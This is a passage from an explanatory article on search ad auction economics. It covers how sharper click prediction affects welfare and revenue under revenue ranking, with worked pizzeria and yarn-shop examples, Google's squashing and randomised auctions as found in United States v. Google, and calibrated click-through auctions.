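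**Any wrongly ordered pair was already in the wrong order.** Suppose the new ranking places ad 1 above ad 2 although ad 2 has the higher realised value. Let p stand for new relevance, v for value per click and φ for alpha-virtual value, which is positive for both ads. Ad 1 has the higher score, so p₁φ₁ ≥ p₂φ₂. Ad 2 has the higher realised value, so p₁v₁ < p₂v₂. Rearranging both inequalities gives:

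φ₁/φ₂ ≥ p₂/p₁ > v₁/v₂

The ratio of ad 1's alpha-virtual value to ad 2's is larger than v₁/v₂, the ratio of their values per click. By the previous step, this is possible only if v₁/v₂ is above 1. Then p₂/p₁ is also above 1, so ad 2 is more relevant. Because the refinement is flip-spread, ad 2's old advantage in relevance was no larger than its new one, and ad 2 may even have been less relevant than ad 1. Using the old relevances can therefore only help ad 1, so the old ranking also placed it above ad 2.

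Suppose that, under revenue ranking, the distant pizzeria values a click at 0.9 and the local one at 0.6. The local ad has the higher realised value, 0.60 against 0.45, but the distant ad wins the slot, as it did when the relevances were equal, because its score is higher, 0.40 against 0.20. If the local pizzeria instead values a click at 0.75, its score is 0.50, and the refinement moves the slot to the local ad, which is worth more per showing.

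**No change of order reduces welfare.** A refinement doesn't affect which ads the platform excludes, because that depends on the sign of the alpha-virtual value, so the old and new rankings contain the same ads. We can turn the old ranking into the new one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring ads whose order differs in the new ranking. By the pairwise result, each swap moves up an ad whose realised value is at least as high as that of the ad it replaces. The welfare gain is the difference between the two slots' factors multiplied by the difference between the two realised values, which is never negative.

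In this example, three ads each have an old relevance of 0.6 and compete for three slots with factors of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. For one group of users, the refinement changes the relevances as follows.

| | Ad A | Ad B | Ad C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value per click | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| New relevance | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Realised value | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Relevance times virtual value | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

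The old revenue ranking was A, B, C, which produces welfare of 0.650 for these users. Swapping A and B raises welfare to 0.755, and then swapping A and C raises it to about 0.828, giving the new revenue ranking, B, C, A. The best order is C, B, A, with welfare of about 0.868, but the refinement leaves B above C.

The preprint states the pairwise result for all regular distributions, but its proof relies on a monotone hazard rate, and the result fails for some regular distributions without one. The proof also requires all values to come from the same distribution, because it uses the values alone to determine which ad has the smaller rent relative to its value.

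The argument doesn't need the full monotone hazard rate condition, only that the rent never rises as a share of value. For example, if F(v) = 1 − 1/v² for values of at least 1, the rent is always half the value. This distribution fails the monotone hazard rate condition because the rent rises with value, but every virtual value is half the corresponding value, so revenue ranking and value ranking produce the same order. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen point out that the weaker condition is fragile. If the rent rises with value, adding a large enough constant to every value makes the share rise too.

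### The two pizzerias with uniform values

Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen confirm that refinement does no harm in the pizza example when values are uniformly distributed. Refinement would do harm only if the local pizzeria's value were less than half the distant one's while its virtual value was more than half the distant one's. This can't happen with uniform values, because the ratio between two virtual values is always further from one than the ratio between the values themselves.

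To calculate the size of the gain, suppose the pizzerias' values are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. With a relevance of 1 and the revenue-maximising reserve of 0.5, two such ads gave average welfare of 7/12 and average revenue of 5/12. Before the refinement, both pizzerias have a relevance of 0.75, which reduces these averages to 7/16 and 5/16.

After the refinement, the local ad has a relevance of 1 and the distant ad 0.5. The reserve is still 0.5 per click, and there are four equally likely cases.

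| Values of at least 0.5 | Winner | Average welfare | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | None | 0 | 0 |
| Local only | Local | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Distant only | Distant | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Both | Local, three times in four | 17/24 | 13/24 |

When both values are at least 0.5, the local ad's score is uniform between 0 and 1, and the distant ad's is uniform between 0 and 0.5. If the distant ad's score is u, the higher score averages (1 + u²)/2. Since u² averages 1/12, the winning score averages 13/24. By Myerson's lemma, this is also the average revenue.

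Each value lies halfway between its virtual value and 1, so the winner's realised value lies halfway between its score and its relevance. In this case, the winner's relevance averages 7/8, so welfare averages 17/24. Averaging over the four cases gives welfare of 11/24 and revenue of 31/96.

The local ad's realised value is uniform between 0 and 1, and the distant ad's is uniform between 0 and 0.5. Under value ranking without a reserve, welfare is the average of the higher value, which is 13/24, and revenue is the average of the lower value. The two values sum to 3/4 on average, so revenue is 3/4 − 13/24 = 5/24.

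For comparison, a platform could keep the reserve of 0.5 but otherwise rank by value. The local ad would then win whenever its value is at least 0.5, and its price would be the reserve, because the distant ad's realised value never exceeds 0.5.

| Ranking rule | Welfare before | Welfare after | Revenue before | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By value, no reserve | 1/2 | 13/24 | 1/4 | 5/24 |
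| By value, reserve of 0.5 | 7/16 | 15/32 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| By virtual value | 7/16 | 11/24 | 5/16 | 31/96 |

If the highest possible value of a click is 96 cents, sharper prediction under revenue ranking raises welfare from 42 to 44 cents per showing, revenue from 30 to 31, and the advertisers' share from 12 to 13. Under value ranking without a reserve, it raises welfare from 48 to 52 cents, but revenue falls from 24 to 20 and the advertisers' share rises from 24 to 32. The reserve alone prevents this loss and keeps revenue at 30 cents. Also changing the order raises revenue by one cent but lowers welfare by one cent.

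### When more competitors raise revenue

The fall in revenue under value ranking depends on having few competitors. *When Does Improved Targeting Increase Revenue?* (Hummel and McAfee, 2016) compares second-price auctions in which advertisers know exactly what each showing is worth to them with auctions in which they know only the average. This comparison is closely related to refinement. If information about the user only multiplies advertisers' values, the result is the same whether the platform uses it to adjust the scores or shares it with advertisers so they can adjust their bids.

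Hummel and McAfee found that better information always lowers revenue with two bidders and can raise or lower it with three. With four or more, it raises revenue if the bidders' values come from the same distribution with a monotone hazard rate. When some bidders are stronger than others, the effect depends on how dominant the strongest is. In one model, better information raises revenue if the most frequent winner wins less than 30.4% of the time.

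The turning point comes later for the pizzerias, because their values per click already differ before the platform learns the city. With two pizzerias in each city and no reserve, learning the city lowers revenue under value ranking from 0.450 to 0.429. With three in each city, it raises revenue from 0.536 to 0.545, because a local pizzeria usually has a strong local rival. Many real auctions may have enough competition for better prediction to raise revenue. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* (2026) notes that most empirical studies find that richer targeting information raises ad prices and publishers' revenue.

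### Two meanings of "closer"

Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen say their theorem shows that the platform's ranking moves closer to the efficient one. This is true if "the efficient one" means the ranking with the highest welfare given the refined predictions. In the pizza example, that ranking produces welfare of 13/24, or 54 cents. The revenue-maximising auction falls short of this by 5/48 (10 cents) before the refinement and by 1/12 (8 cents) afterwards.

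The reserve excludes ads with low values, which accounts for 7 of those cents both before and after the refinement, since a better click predictor doesn't change the reserve. The rest comes from showing the wrong one of two eligible ads, and the refinement cuts this loss from 3 cents to 1. The theorem's proof concerns only this second loss. Even a perfect click predictor would leave the 7 cents lost to the reserve, which is most of the inefficiency in this example.

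"Closer" could also mean closer to what value ranking would achieve with the same information. By this measure, the refinement moves the revenue-maximising auction further from efficiency. Before the refinement, value ranking produces 48 cents and revenue ranking 42, a gap of 1/16 of a dollar (about 6 cents). Afterwards they produce 52 and 44 cents, a gap of 1/12 of a dollar (about 8 cents).

The two comparisons of the same auction differ because the refinement also improves value ranking. When the two ads looked equally relevant, both rules put the ad with the higher value first, and the entire 6-cent gap came from the reserve. Once the relevances differ, the rules sometimes put different ads first, which adds a cent to the gap. The loss from the reserve also grows by a cent, because value ranking now gets more value from the showings that the reserve leaves empty.

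Switching from revenue ranking to value ranking would therefore add more welfare after the refinement than before it, even though the refinement makes revenue ranking more efficient.

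## When a sharper prediction lowers efficiency

The welfare theorem requires a flip-spread refinement and advertisers whose values come from one distribution with a monotone hazard rate. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen show that a sharper click predictor can lower auction welfare if any of these conditions fails. Their counterexamples have two advertisers, one slot and a revenue-maximising platform. All virtual values are positive, so the platform excludes nobody and any welfare loss comes from showing the wrong ad.

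### Heavy-tailed values

One counterexample keeps the two pizzerias but changes the distribution of their values. It starts from F(v) = 1 − 1/v, where the information rent equals the value. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen cut this distribution off at 1,000, so that the average is finite, and then add 1 to every value. Measured in cents, a click is worth between 2 cents and $10.01, and the formulas become:

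F(v) = (1000/999) × (1 − 1/(v − 1))

information rent = (v − 1) − (v − 1)²/1000

virtual value = 1 + (v − 1)²/1000

The rent rises with value up to about $5, because higher values become rarer only gradually. When a platform lowers a posted price by a cent, it loses a cent on about 10 existing buyers for each buyer it gains if the new price is 11 cents, and on about 90 if the new price is 101 cents.

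| Value per click (cents) | Information rent | Rent as a share of value | Virtual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 11 | 9.9 | 90% | 1.1 |
| 101 | 90 | 89% | 11 |
| 501 | 250 | 50% | 251 |
| 1,001 | 0 | 0% | 1,001 |

The rent is largest as a share of an advertiser's value, at 94%, when that value is about 32 cents. Around 97% of advertisers have values below that, and their virtual values all lie between 1.0 and 1.9 cents. The platform therefore ranks most ads almost entirely by relevance.

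This does no harm while both pizzerias have a relevance of 0.75, because even a tiny difference in virtual value is then enough to rank the higher-value ad first. Once the platform knows the user's city, the local ad is twice as relevant as the distant one. If the local pizzeria values a click at 2 cents, the distant one must now value a click at about 33 cents to win. If the distant pizzeria values a click at 11 cents, its ad is worth 5.5 cents per showing and the local ad only 2 cents, but the local ad wins with a score of 1.0 against 0.55.

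The refinement helps when the distant pizzeria's value is only slightly higher, for instance 3 cents against 2. Over all possible values, Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen calculate that the losses exceed the gains by 0.1473 cents per showing, about 1.5% of the 9.63 cents of welfare that the auction produced before the refinement. Revenue rises by 10%, from 2.24 to 2.47 cents, so advertisers lose about 0.37 cents.

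The example needs both a heavy tail and a minimum value that every advertiser shares. Without the extra cent, the rent would be v − v²/1000, a falling share of the value, and the theorem's argument would still hold.

### A chain and a local pizzeria

Another counterexample uses a refinement that isn't flip-spread. A national pizza chain competes with a single pizzeria in San Francisco. The chain's ad has a relevance of 0.8 everywhere. The pizzeria's ad has an average relevance of 0.1, but the platform learns that it is 0.4 for users in San Francisco, who are about a quarter of the total, and close to zero for everyone else. For San Francisco users, the ratio of the chain's relevance to the pizzeria's falls from 8 to 2, so the chain's ad is still the more relevant one.

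Both advertisers' values are uniform between $3 and $5, so the virtual value is 2v − 5. The chain's ad is always worth more to its advertiser, at least 0.8 × $3 = $2.40 per showing, while the local ad is worth at most 0.4 × $5 = $2.00. Before the refinement, the chain always wins, because its score is at least 0.80 and the local ad's is at most 0.50. Afterwards, writing v₁ for the chain's value and v₂ for the local pizzeria's, the local ad wins if:

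0.4 × (2v₂ − 5) > 0.8 × (2v₁ − 5), which simplifies to v₂ > 2v₁ − 2.5

On a graph of the two values, the possible pairs fill a square with sides of 2. The pairs for which the local ad wins fill a right-angled triangle in one corner, with legs of 0.75 and 1.5. The triangle has an area of 0.5625 and the square has an area of 4, so the less valuable ad wins 14% of these auctions.

In the auctions that the local ad wins, the average values are $3.25 for the chain and $4.50 for the local pizzeria, given by the centre of the triangle. The chain's ad is worth $2.60 per showing and the local ad $1.80, so each of these auctions loses $0.80 of welfare on average. The average winning score rises by $0.40, from $1.20 to $1.60. Multiplying the $0.80 and the $0.40 by 14.06% gives the changes in welfare and winning score per San Francisco query.

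| Per San Francisco query | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auction welfare | $3.200 | $3.0875 | −$0.1125 |
| Revenue | $2.400 | $2.456 | +$0.056 |
| Kept by advertisers | $0.800 | $0.631 | −$0.169 |

Nothing changes for users elsewhere, so across all queries welfare falls by about 3 cents and revenue rises by about 1.4 cents. A platform that ranked by value, or one with an alpha of 0.25 or less, would show the chain to everyone, with or without the location.

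### Advertisers with different values

A flip-spread refinement can also lower efficiency if the advertisers' values come from different distributions. Suppose the local pizzeria's value is uniform between $1.20 and $2.00, perhaps because it earns less per order, while the chain's is still uniform between $3 and $5. For San Francisco users, the refinement raises the local ad's relevance from 0.25 to 1, above the chain's 0.8. This is a flip, which the theorem would normally allow.

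The local ad is now worth between $1.20 and $2.00 per showing, as in the previous example. Its virtual value is 2v − 2, so its scores range from 0.40 to 2.00, as before. The local ad again wins 14% of the auctions, and welfare falls by the same $0.1125.

The rent depends on where an advertiser's value lies in its own distribution. A chain that values a click at $3.25 is near the bottom of its range, so its rent is $1.75. A local pizzeria that values a click at $1.80 is near the top of its range, so its rent is $0.20. The platform shows the pizzeria's ad because it is holding out for a higher price from the chain.

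### Why closer rivals matter

In each counterexample, the same ad has the higher realised value before and after the refinement, but its lead shrinks. With heavy-tailed values of 11 and 2 cents, the ratio of the distant ad's realised value to the local ad's falls from 5.5 to 2.75. In San Francisco, the lead falls from at least $1.90 per showing to as little as $0.40.

The platform loses less revenue by turning away the leading advertiser when that advertiser's lead is smaller. Before the refinement, the chain can win with any bid, so it pays the minimum of $3 a click, or $2.40 per showing. The platform could demand more, but if the chain refused, the platform would show the local ad and earn at most $0.50.

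When the local ad's relevance rises to 0.4, this demand becomes worthwhile. If the local pizzeria values a click at $4.50, the chain has to bid at least $3.50 to win. A chain that values a click at $4 still wins and pays $2.80 per showing, but one that values it at $3.25 loses, and the platform collects $1.60 from the pizzeria instead of $2.40 from the chain. On average, the platform gains more from the higher payments than it gives up when the chain loses, so revenue rises even though some showings go to the less valuable ad.

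### How restrictive the value conditions are

Real bids can violate even regularity, a weaker condition than a monotone hazard rate. Celis, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *Buy-it-now or Take-a-chance*, examined bids on Microsoft's exchange for display ads, which are banners on websites. For the most popular slot of one large publisher, they found that estimated virtual values did not rise steadily with the bid, so the distribution was not regular. The gap between the two highest bids was on average larger than the sale price. They attribute this pattern to targeting, because an advertiser bids much more for a user who matches its audience than for anyone else. They also argue that targeting makes advertisers' values correlated, because those interested in the same region want the same users.

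But these bids are for showings, so they combine the value of a click with the chance of getting one. Some of the variation that Celis and colleagues found would count as relevance in Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen's model, so their finding doesn't settle how irregular the values per click are. Heavy-tailed values seem plausible for display ads. Arnosti, Beck and Milgrom (2016), in *Adverse Selection and Auction Design for Internet Display Advertising*, prove an efficiency guarantee for an auction in which advertisers' values are heavy-tailed.

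The theorem's argument still works for many heavy-tailed distributions, because it requires only that the rent never rise as a share of the value. The lognormal is one of them. For example, if the median is 1 and the logarithm of the value has a standard deviation of 1, the rent rises from 1.8 at a value of 2.7 to 3.1 at a value of 7.4, but its share of the value falls from 66% to 42%.

The value conditions also matter less if the platform uses a simple ranking rule. The theorem's proof relies on how the platform scores each value, and holds for any distribution if every advertiser faces the same suitable rule and bids truthfully. Squashing qualifies, and so does ranking by (bid − reserve) × relevance, since the reserve takes a smaller share of a higher bid. Heavy tails and unequal advertisers are therefore mainly a problem for platforms that estimate the distributions and rank by virtual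 value.

Simple rules don't remove the need for a flip-spread refinement. In the chain example, subtracting a reserve of $2.50 from every bid gives the same ranking as virtual values, since 2v − 5 is twice v − 2.5. Squashing with a power of 0.5 would also let the local ad win some San Francisco auctions it could never win before.

### Refining an already detailed predictor

An auction that has been ranking ads by bid alone can adopt its first click predictor without lowering welfare, if the predictions are accurate and the value conditions hold. This is because ranking by bid alone treats all competing ads alike, and any refinement of a predictor that does so is flip-spread.

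Later improvements rarely meet the theorem's condition. When two ads' old relevances differ, almost any refinement brings them closer together for some users, and the theorem then applies only if the refinement closes or reverses the gap. A small improvement can't do this unless the two ads were already almost equally relevant. The condition must also hold for every pair of competing ads, which means 28 pairs for eight ads. Large search engines already have detailed predictors and improve them in small steps, so most of their new models probably fail the condition.

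Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen argue that whenever two ads' relevances move closer together without changing order, welfare falls for some pair of values. They choose values whose virtual values are just above zero, where small differences in value have large effects on the ranking. For example, if values are uniform between 0 and 1, advertisers who value a click at 0.52 and 0.55 have virtual values of 0.04 and 0.10. If the first ad has a relevance of 0.8 and the second ad's relevance rises from 0.1 to 0.4, the second ad wins, and welfare falls from 0.416 to 0.22. They state the result for every distribution with a monotone hazard rate, but it can fail when virtual values stay well above zero. With values between $3 and $5, raising the second ad's relevance from 0.1 to only 0.15 would never change the winner.

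A refinement that fails the condition can still raise welfare on average. Sundararajan and Talgam-Cohen kept the chain's relevance at 0.8, varied the local ad's, and compared revenue ranking with the efficient ranking. They conclude that refinements raise efficiency when the local ad's relevance starts above 0.4 and moves closer to the chain's. This is true on average across all users, but not for every group.

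Suppose the local ad's relevance is 0.5 on average, and the platform learns that it is 0.4 for half the users and 0.6 for the rest.

| Local ad's true relevance | Change in welfare per query |
|---|---|
| 0.4 | +$0.093 |
| 0.6 | −$0.037 |
| Average | +$0.028 |

The old predictor overstated the local ad's relevance for the first group, so the platform showed it to them too often. For the second group, the higher prediction gives a revenue-seeking platform more reason to show the local ad even when the chain's ad is worth more. The gain from the first group outweighs the loss from the second, and in this example any refinement that starts from a local relevance above about 0.38 raises average welfare.

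The original counterexample is more unusual, because the local ad starts as a very weak competitor and becomes a serious one for some users without overtaking the chain. Better predictions probably raise average welfare in most markets where the leading ads are roughly comparable, although they can still lower it for some groups of queries. Losses are more likely when a niche advertiser faces a dominant brand.

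### Segment values and automated bidding

Later research has found other ways better information can lower welfare. In the theorem's model, the platform learns only about click rates. *Designing Ad Auctions with Targeting Information* studies advertisers whose value per click also varies between audience segments, in ways only they know. It simulates several kinds of auction using bids from 9.6 million auctions on a retail platform, with 72 segments.

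In the simulated auction that maximised revenue from a single bid per advertiser, total welfare was about 15% lower when advertisers learned the user's segment, and the platform sold 23% of showings instead of 46%. Under the generalized second-price auction, revealing the segment raised welfare by about 4%.

In an example from the same paper, one advertiser faces two equally likely segments, and its values in them are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. If the advertiser knows the segment, the platform's best price is 0.5, half the showings sell, and welfare is 0.375. If it doesn't, it bids its average value, which is more likely to be near the middle of the range than its value in either segment. The best price is then 0.41, two thirds of the showings sell, and welfare rises to 0.41. Knowing the segment lowers welfare here because more slots go empty, whereas in the theorem's model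 a refinement never changes which ads the reserve excludes.

The information itself does not necessarily cause the loss. The paper proposes an auction in which advertisers bid separately for each segment while the platform keeps the user's actual segment secret. In the simulations, this auction produced more welfare than all the others, even though it used the segments to choose the ads.

Automated bidding can lower efficiency even when the platform isn't trying to maximise revenue. Many advertisers now use software that buys as many conversions as it can while keeping the average cost per conversion below a target. Badanidiyuru gives an example with two such advertisers, A and B, in four second-price auctions. A conversion is worth $10 to A and $1 to B, and these values are also their targets. In one of the auctions, A's ad has a 5% chance of producing a conversion and B's has a 30% chance,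 so showing the ad is worth 50 cents to A and 30 cents to B.

A wins this auction when predictions are coarse, but B wins it when they are exact, because B's software gets other conversions cheaply and can overpay for this one while still meeting its average target. Across the four auctions, welfare and revenue each fall from $3.23 to $3.03, or by 6.2%.

Badanidiyuru also constructs a first-price auction in which advertisers have limited budgets and better predictions lower revenue by 16.8%. These examples prove that such losses are possible, but he does not establish how often they occur in deployed systems. He recommends that platforms test new models in simulations or experiments before assuming that better predictions will improve the market.

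## How Google's search auction departed from ranking by value

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled in *United States v. Google* that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. Most of the case concerned Google's payments to be the default search engine on phones and browsers, but the judge also examined how Google had changed its ad auction, to decide whether it had power over ad prices. His findings are an unusually detailed public account of how a large platform adjusts a ranking that starts from bids and predicted clicks.

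### The score

Google ranks competing text ads by a score it calls long-term value:

score = bid × predicted click rate − cost to users' future attention

The last term is an estimate of how much showing the ad will reduce users' attention to later ads. Before this deduction, the two yarn shops score 15.3 cents for A (100 cents × 15.3%) and 13.0 cents for B (125 cents × 10.4%). If the deduction is 1 cent for A and zero for B, A still wins with 14.3 cents. But the lowest bid that keeps A in first place rises from 85 to about 92 cents, because A's bid must also make up for the deduction. If A's deduction were 3 cents, B would win.

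This deduction can change the ad order that today's clicks would justify, but it doesn't necessarily reduce efficiency, because advertisers also lose when users click less next month. Users benefit from the deduction only if disliking an ad makes them click fewer ads later, so an ad that wastes their time without making them warier receives no deduction.

### Squashing

Google's version of squashing raised an ad's score according to how far its predicted click rate fell below the highest in the auction. In the yarn auction, Google would predict both click rates, then move B's part of the way towards A's. It would rank the ads using the adjusted rate and charge the winner the lowest bid that would have kept its score above the runner-up's.

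The table shows the effect of increasingly large adjustments, which correspond to squashing powers of 1, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5. It assumes one slot and leaves out the attention cost.

| Click rate used for B | Winner | Price per click | Auction welfare per showing | Revenue per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4% (no squashing) | A | 85 cents | 15.3 cents | 13.0 cents |
| 11.2% | A | 92 cents | 15.3 cents | 14.0 cents |
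| 12.1% | A | 99 cents | 15.3 cents | 15.2 cents |
| 12.6% | B | 121 cents | 13.0 cents | 12.6 cents |

In the first three rows, users see the same ad and auction welfare doesn't change, but A's price rises by 17%. In the last row, the adjustment is so large that the less valuable ad wins, and revenue is lower than without squashing.

The court found that about 95% of queries showed the same ads before and after squashing, so squashing mostly raised prices without changing the ads. The loss of auction welfare on the remaining queries was probably small, because mild squashing reorders only ads with close scores.

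Only about half of the price increase lasted once advertisers had adjusted. If squashing had raised A's price from 85 to 92 cents, the price would have settled at around 88 cents. In the simple one-slot model, A has no reason to adjust, because A's bid still has no effect on the price A pays. Real advertisers face several slots, have limited budgets, and often use software that aims for a target cost per sale. Any of these could lead them to bid less when prices rise.

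### Randomising the order

Google later introduced a randomised generalized second-price auction. It ranks ads by score, but when the top two scores are close, it sometimes puts the runner-up first.

Suppose Google swaps the top two ads a quarter of the time whenever the runner-up's score is at least 80% of the leader's. In the yarn auction, B's score is 85% of A's, so if there is one slot, A appears in it three quarters of the time. Average auction welfare falls from 15.3 to 14.7 cents. The loss would be smaller with a second slot, because the displaced ad would move down instead of disappearing.

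A can avoid the swap by bidding about 107 cents, which raises its score above 16.25 cents. If its price still depends on B's score, A pays 85 cents a click, so it gains from bidding 107 even though a click is worth only 100 cents to it. A's higher bid then raises the price for any advertiser that has to beat A in another auction. Bids, which the ranking depends on, also become a less reliable guide to what clicks are worth.

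If predictions are accurate and bids truthful, every swap lowers auction welfare because it promotes the ad with the lower realised value. Squashing leaves most rankings unchanged, so randomisation seems the clearer departure from efficiency. Randomisation also raised revenue, which was still 5.74% higher two months after the launch.

### Runaway winners

Google said it made these changes to stop runaway winners, advertisers whose predicted click rates are so high that rivals have little chance of outbidding them. If A's click rate were 40%, for example, B's score of 13.0 cents would set A's price at 33 cents for a click worth 100 cents, and B would have to bid 385 cents to win.

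In the auction model, an ad with the highest realised value on every query should win every time, however little it pays. Its low payments are a problem for revenue but not for efficiency. Preventing the ad from always winning would raise welfare only for reasons the model leaves out. The predictor might be overestimating the ad's click rate, rivals might leave a market they can never win, or users might prefer more variety.

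The judge contrasted Google's explanation with its internal records, which treated the changes as ways to raise prices. A year later, when deciding what Google must do about its violations, he repeated his finding in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that Google "took care to avoid blowback from advertisers". It raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake the increases for the auction's ordinary fluctuations.

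These findings are strong evidence that Google could raise prices without losing customers, which was the legal question, but weaker evidence about efficiency. A price increase that leaves the ads in the same order doesn't change auction welfare, and a change that Google made for profit could still have prevented some bad rankings.

### What the court ordered

The remedies opinion requires Google to disclose material changes to its auctions for search text ads. The Justice Department and the states had asked for a monthly report on every change, but a Google executive testified that this could mean thousands of disclosures a year. The court instead told the plaintiffs and a technical committee to decide which changes Google must report. It suggested they focus on launches, or on changes Google expects to raise the typical advertiser's price by more than some threshold. The judgment lasts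 six years.

The order does not ban squashing or randomisation, or require Google to rank ads by value. A price threshold would probably catch another launch like squashing. It could miss a change that reorders ads without changing average prices, even though this kind of change reduces auction welfare.

Both sides have appealed. Antitrust enforcers want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing ad revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Google wants the court to reverse the finding, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the two sides jointly asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026. A reversal would probably end Google's duty to disclose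 auction changes, since that duty depends on the monopoly finding.

### Recovering revenue from better launches

Google noted in an internal record that squashing would recover revenue it had lost through other launches, and that those launches had created value for users and advertisers. This record is more relevant to efficiency than to the legal case.

The theory predicts this pattern when a platform ranks by value and competition is thin. In the example of the two pizzerias, learning the user's city raised auction welfare but cut revenue from 1/4 to 5/24. Squashing moves the two scores closer together again, which recovers some of the revenue.

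Squashing doesn't have to undo all the efficiency gain. The table shows the effect of squashing on the two pizzerias after the platform has learned the city, with no reserve and values uniform between 0 and 96 cents. With a power of 0, the new information doesn't affect the ranking, so the results are the same as with the old predictor.

| Squashing power | Auction welfare | Revenue | Kept by advertisers |
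|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (value ranking) | 52 cents | 20 cents | 32 cents |
| 0.42 | 51 cents | 24 cents | 27 cents |
| 0.19 | 49.8 cents | 24.5 cents | 25.3 cents |
| 0 (same as before learning the city) | 48 cents | 24 cents | 24 cents |

At a power of 0.42, the platform treats the local ad as a third more relevant than the distant one, when it is twice as relevant. This recovers all the lost revenue and keeps three of the four cents of added welfare. Advertisers lose most of their gain but are still 3 cents better off than before the platform learned the city. Squashing alone earns the most revenue here at a power of 0.19, but that setting brings in only half a cent more than 0.42 does and loses more than half of the efficiency gain.

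Whether squashing harmed efficiency therefore depends on what Google would have done without it. If Google would have held back launches that lost revenue, squashing made better predictions worth launching by recovering the money, and advertisers and Google together gained 3 cents in this example. If Google would have launched them anyway, squashing reduced their combined gain by a cent. The second case seems closer to the facts, because Google was describing revenue it had already lost. But a company that expects to recover such losses may be more willing to accept them.

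The record doesn't establish that better click predictions caused the losses. A launch that shows fewer ads, for instance, can also create value while losing revenue.

### Thin competition in a crowded market

These losses are consistent with Hummel and McAfee's finding that better targeting raises revenue when at least four similar advertisers compete. Popular searches often attract more than four advertisers, but competition is still weak if only one of them is likely to win. For unequal advertisers, Hummel and McAfee's guarantee covers only markets where the most frequent winner takes less than 30.4% of the auctions, and a dominant advertiser would take far more than that.

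Hummel and McAfee derive similar results for auctions with several slots. They also find that revenue can rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, as more bidders become able to use the better information. A launch that helps only the largest advertisers may therefore affect revenue differently from one that helps everyone.

In 2014, Google also removed an option that let advertisers enter auctions only for searches that matched their keywords exactly or with minor grammatical differences. The US District Court for the District of Columbia found that the change raised prices by bringing more advertisers into each auction, which the judge called "thickening" the auctions.

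In the basic model, an extra bidder can't lower welfare under value ranking, because it wins only if its ad is worth more. This assumes the bid reflects what a click from that search is worth to the bidder. A shop that bids 100 cents for "merino yarn" might value a click from "cheap wool blanket" at 20 cents. If Google enters the same bid in both auctions, the shop can displace an advertiser that values the blanket click more. Broader matching can therefore reduce efficiency in the same way as a coarser predictor, even if the click predictions are perfect.

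The court declined to bring back exact matching. It had little recent evidence that advertisers needed the option, and a Google executive had testified that automated bidding largely made it unnecessary.

### Blurring the predictions

A platform can also keep its ranking rule and change the predictions that go into it. *Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Bergemann, Duetting and colleagues, 2021) studies a platform that knows the exact click rates and decides how much of this information to use in the auction. The paper requires the platform's estimates to be calibrated, so that when it estimates a click rate of 76%, users click 76% of the time on average. Squashing fails this test. For example, it might use a rate of 11.2% for a shop whose ad people click 10.4% of the time.

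In their example, two ads compete for one slot, and each is equally likely to have a click rate of 50% or 100%, independently of the other. Suppose the platform knows that both advertisers value a click at 100 cents. If it uses the exact rates, the better ad wins when the rates differ, but its advertiser pays only 50 cents a click. If the platform uses the average of 75% for both, the winning advertiser always pays 100 cents a click, but the platform can't tell the ads apart, so it shows the worse one half the time when their rates differ.

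Bergemann and colleagues found a way to get the advantages of both. When the rates differ, the platform gives the better ad an estimate of 76% and the other 74%, so the better ad wins and pays about 97 cents. If the platform used these estimates only in such cases, they would be badly wrong, because users click the winning ad every time. The platform corrects this when the rates are equal and the order of the ads doesn't matter. It almost always gives both ads an estimate of 76% when both rates are 50%, and 74% when both are 100%, which makes each estimate right on average.

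The method depends on knowing what clicks are worth. *Bayesian Calibrated Click-Through Auctions* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) extends the model to advertisers whose values are private. With one slot, advertisers still bid truthfully whatever estimates the platform uses, because they pay only for actual clicks. Blurring the estimates therefore affects who wins and what they pay, but not what advertisers bid. The platform also can't be sure which ad a small difference in the estimates will favour. If the estimates are almost equal, the slot goes to whichever advertiser bids more, even if its ad is half as relevant.

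The table compares the two cases, with all amounts in cents per showing. The private values are uniform between 0 and 100 cents, and there is no reserve price. With private values, the best estimates when the rates differ are 80% and 70%.

| Estimates used | Welfare, known values | Revenue, known values | Welfare, private values | Revenue, private values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rates | 87.5 | 62.5 | 52.1 | 22.9 |
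| Average for both ads | 75.0 | 75.0 | 50.0 | 25.0 |
| Blurred rates | 87.5 | 86.2 | 50.9 | 25.3 |

Blurring keeps all of the welfare when the platform knows what a click is worth to each advertiser, but advertisers get almost none of it. When these values are private, blurring raises revenue by about 10% but lowers welfare by about 2%. A search engine doesn't know the values, although years of bids may give it a good idea of them.

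Blurring also becomes less profitable relative to using exact click rates as more ads compete. Bergemann and colleagues prove that with two bidders, using the average click rate earns at least as much as any scheme, including using exact rates, in which one ad's estimate carries no information about the other's click rate. In the example with known values, using the average earns 75 cents however many ads compete, while using exact rates earns 62.5 cents with two ads, 75 with three and 84 with four. Hummel and McAfee found a similar turning point.

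When one advertiser is stronger than the other on average, the best scheme reveals less about the ad that wins than about the one that loses. This helps the weaker advertiser compete, and Google gave the same reason for squashing.

Bergemann and colleagues conclude that there may be limits to what a platform gains from more elaborate click prediction, because the best estimates to use in the auction are noisy. This holds for the estimates used to score ads, but in their example the platform must know the exact click rates to favour the better ad. Accurate prediction therefore remains valuable even if the platform then hides most of that information.

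### Keeping information from advertisers

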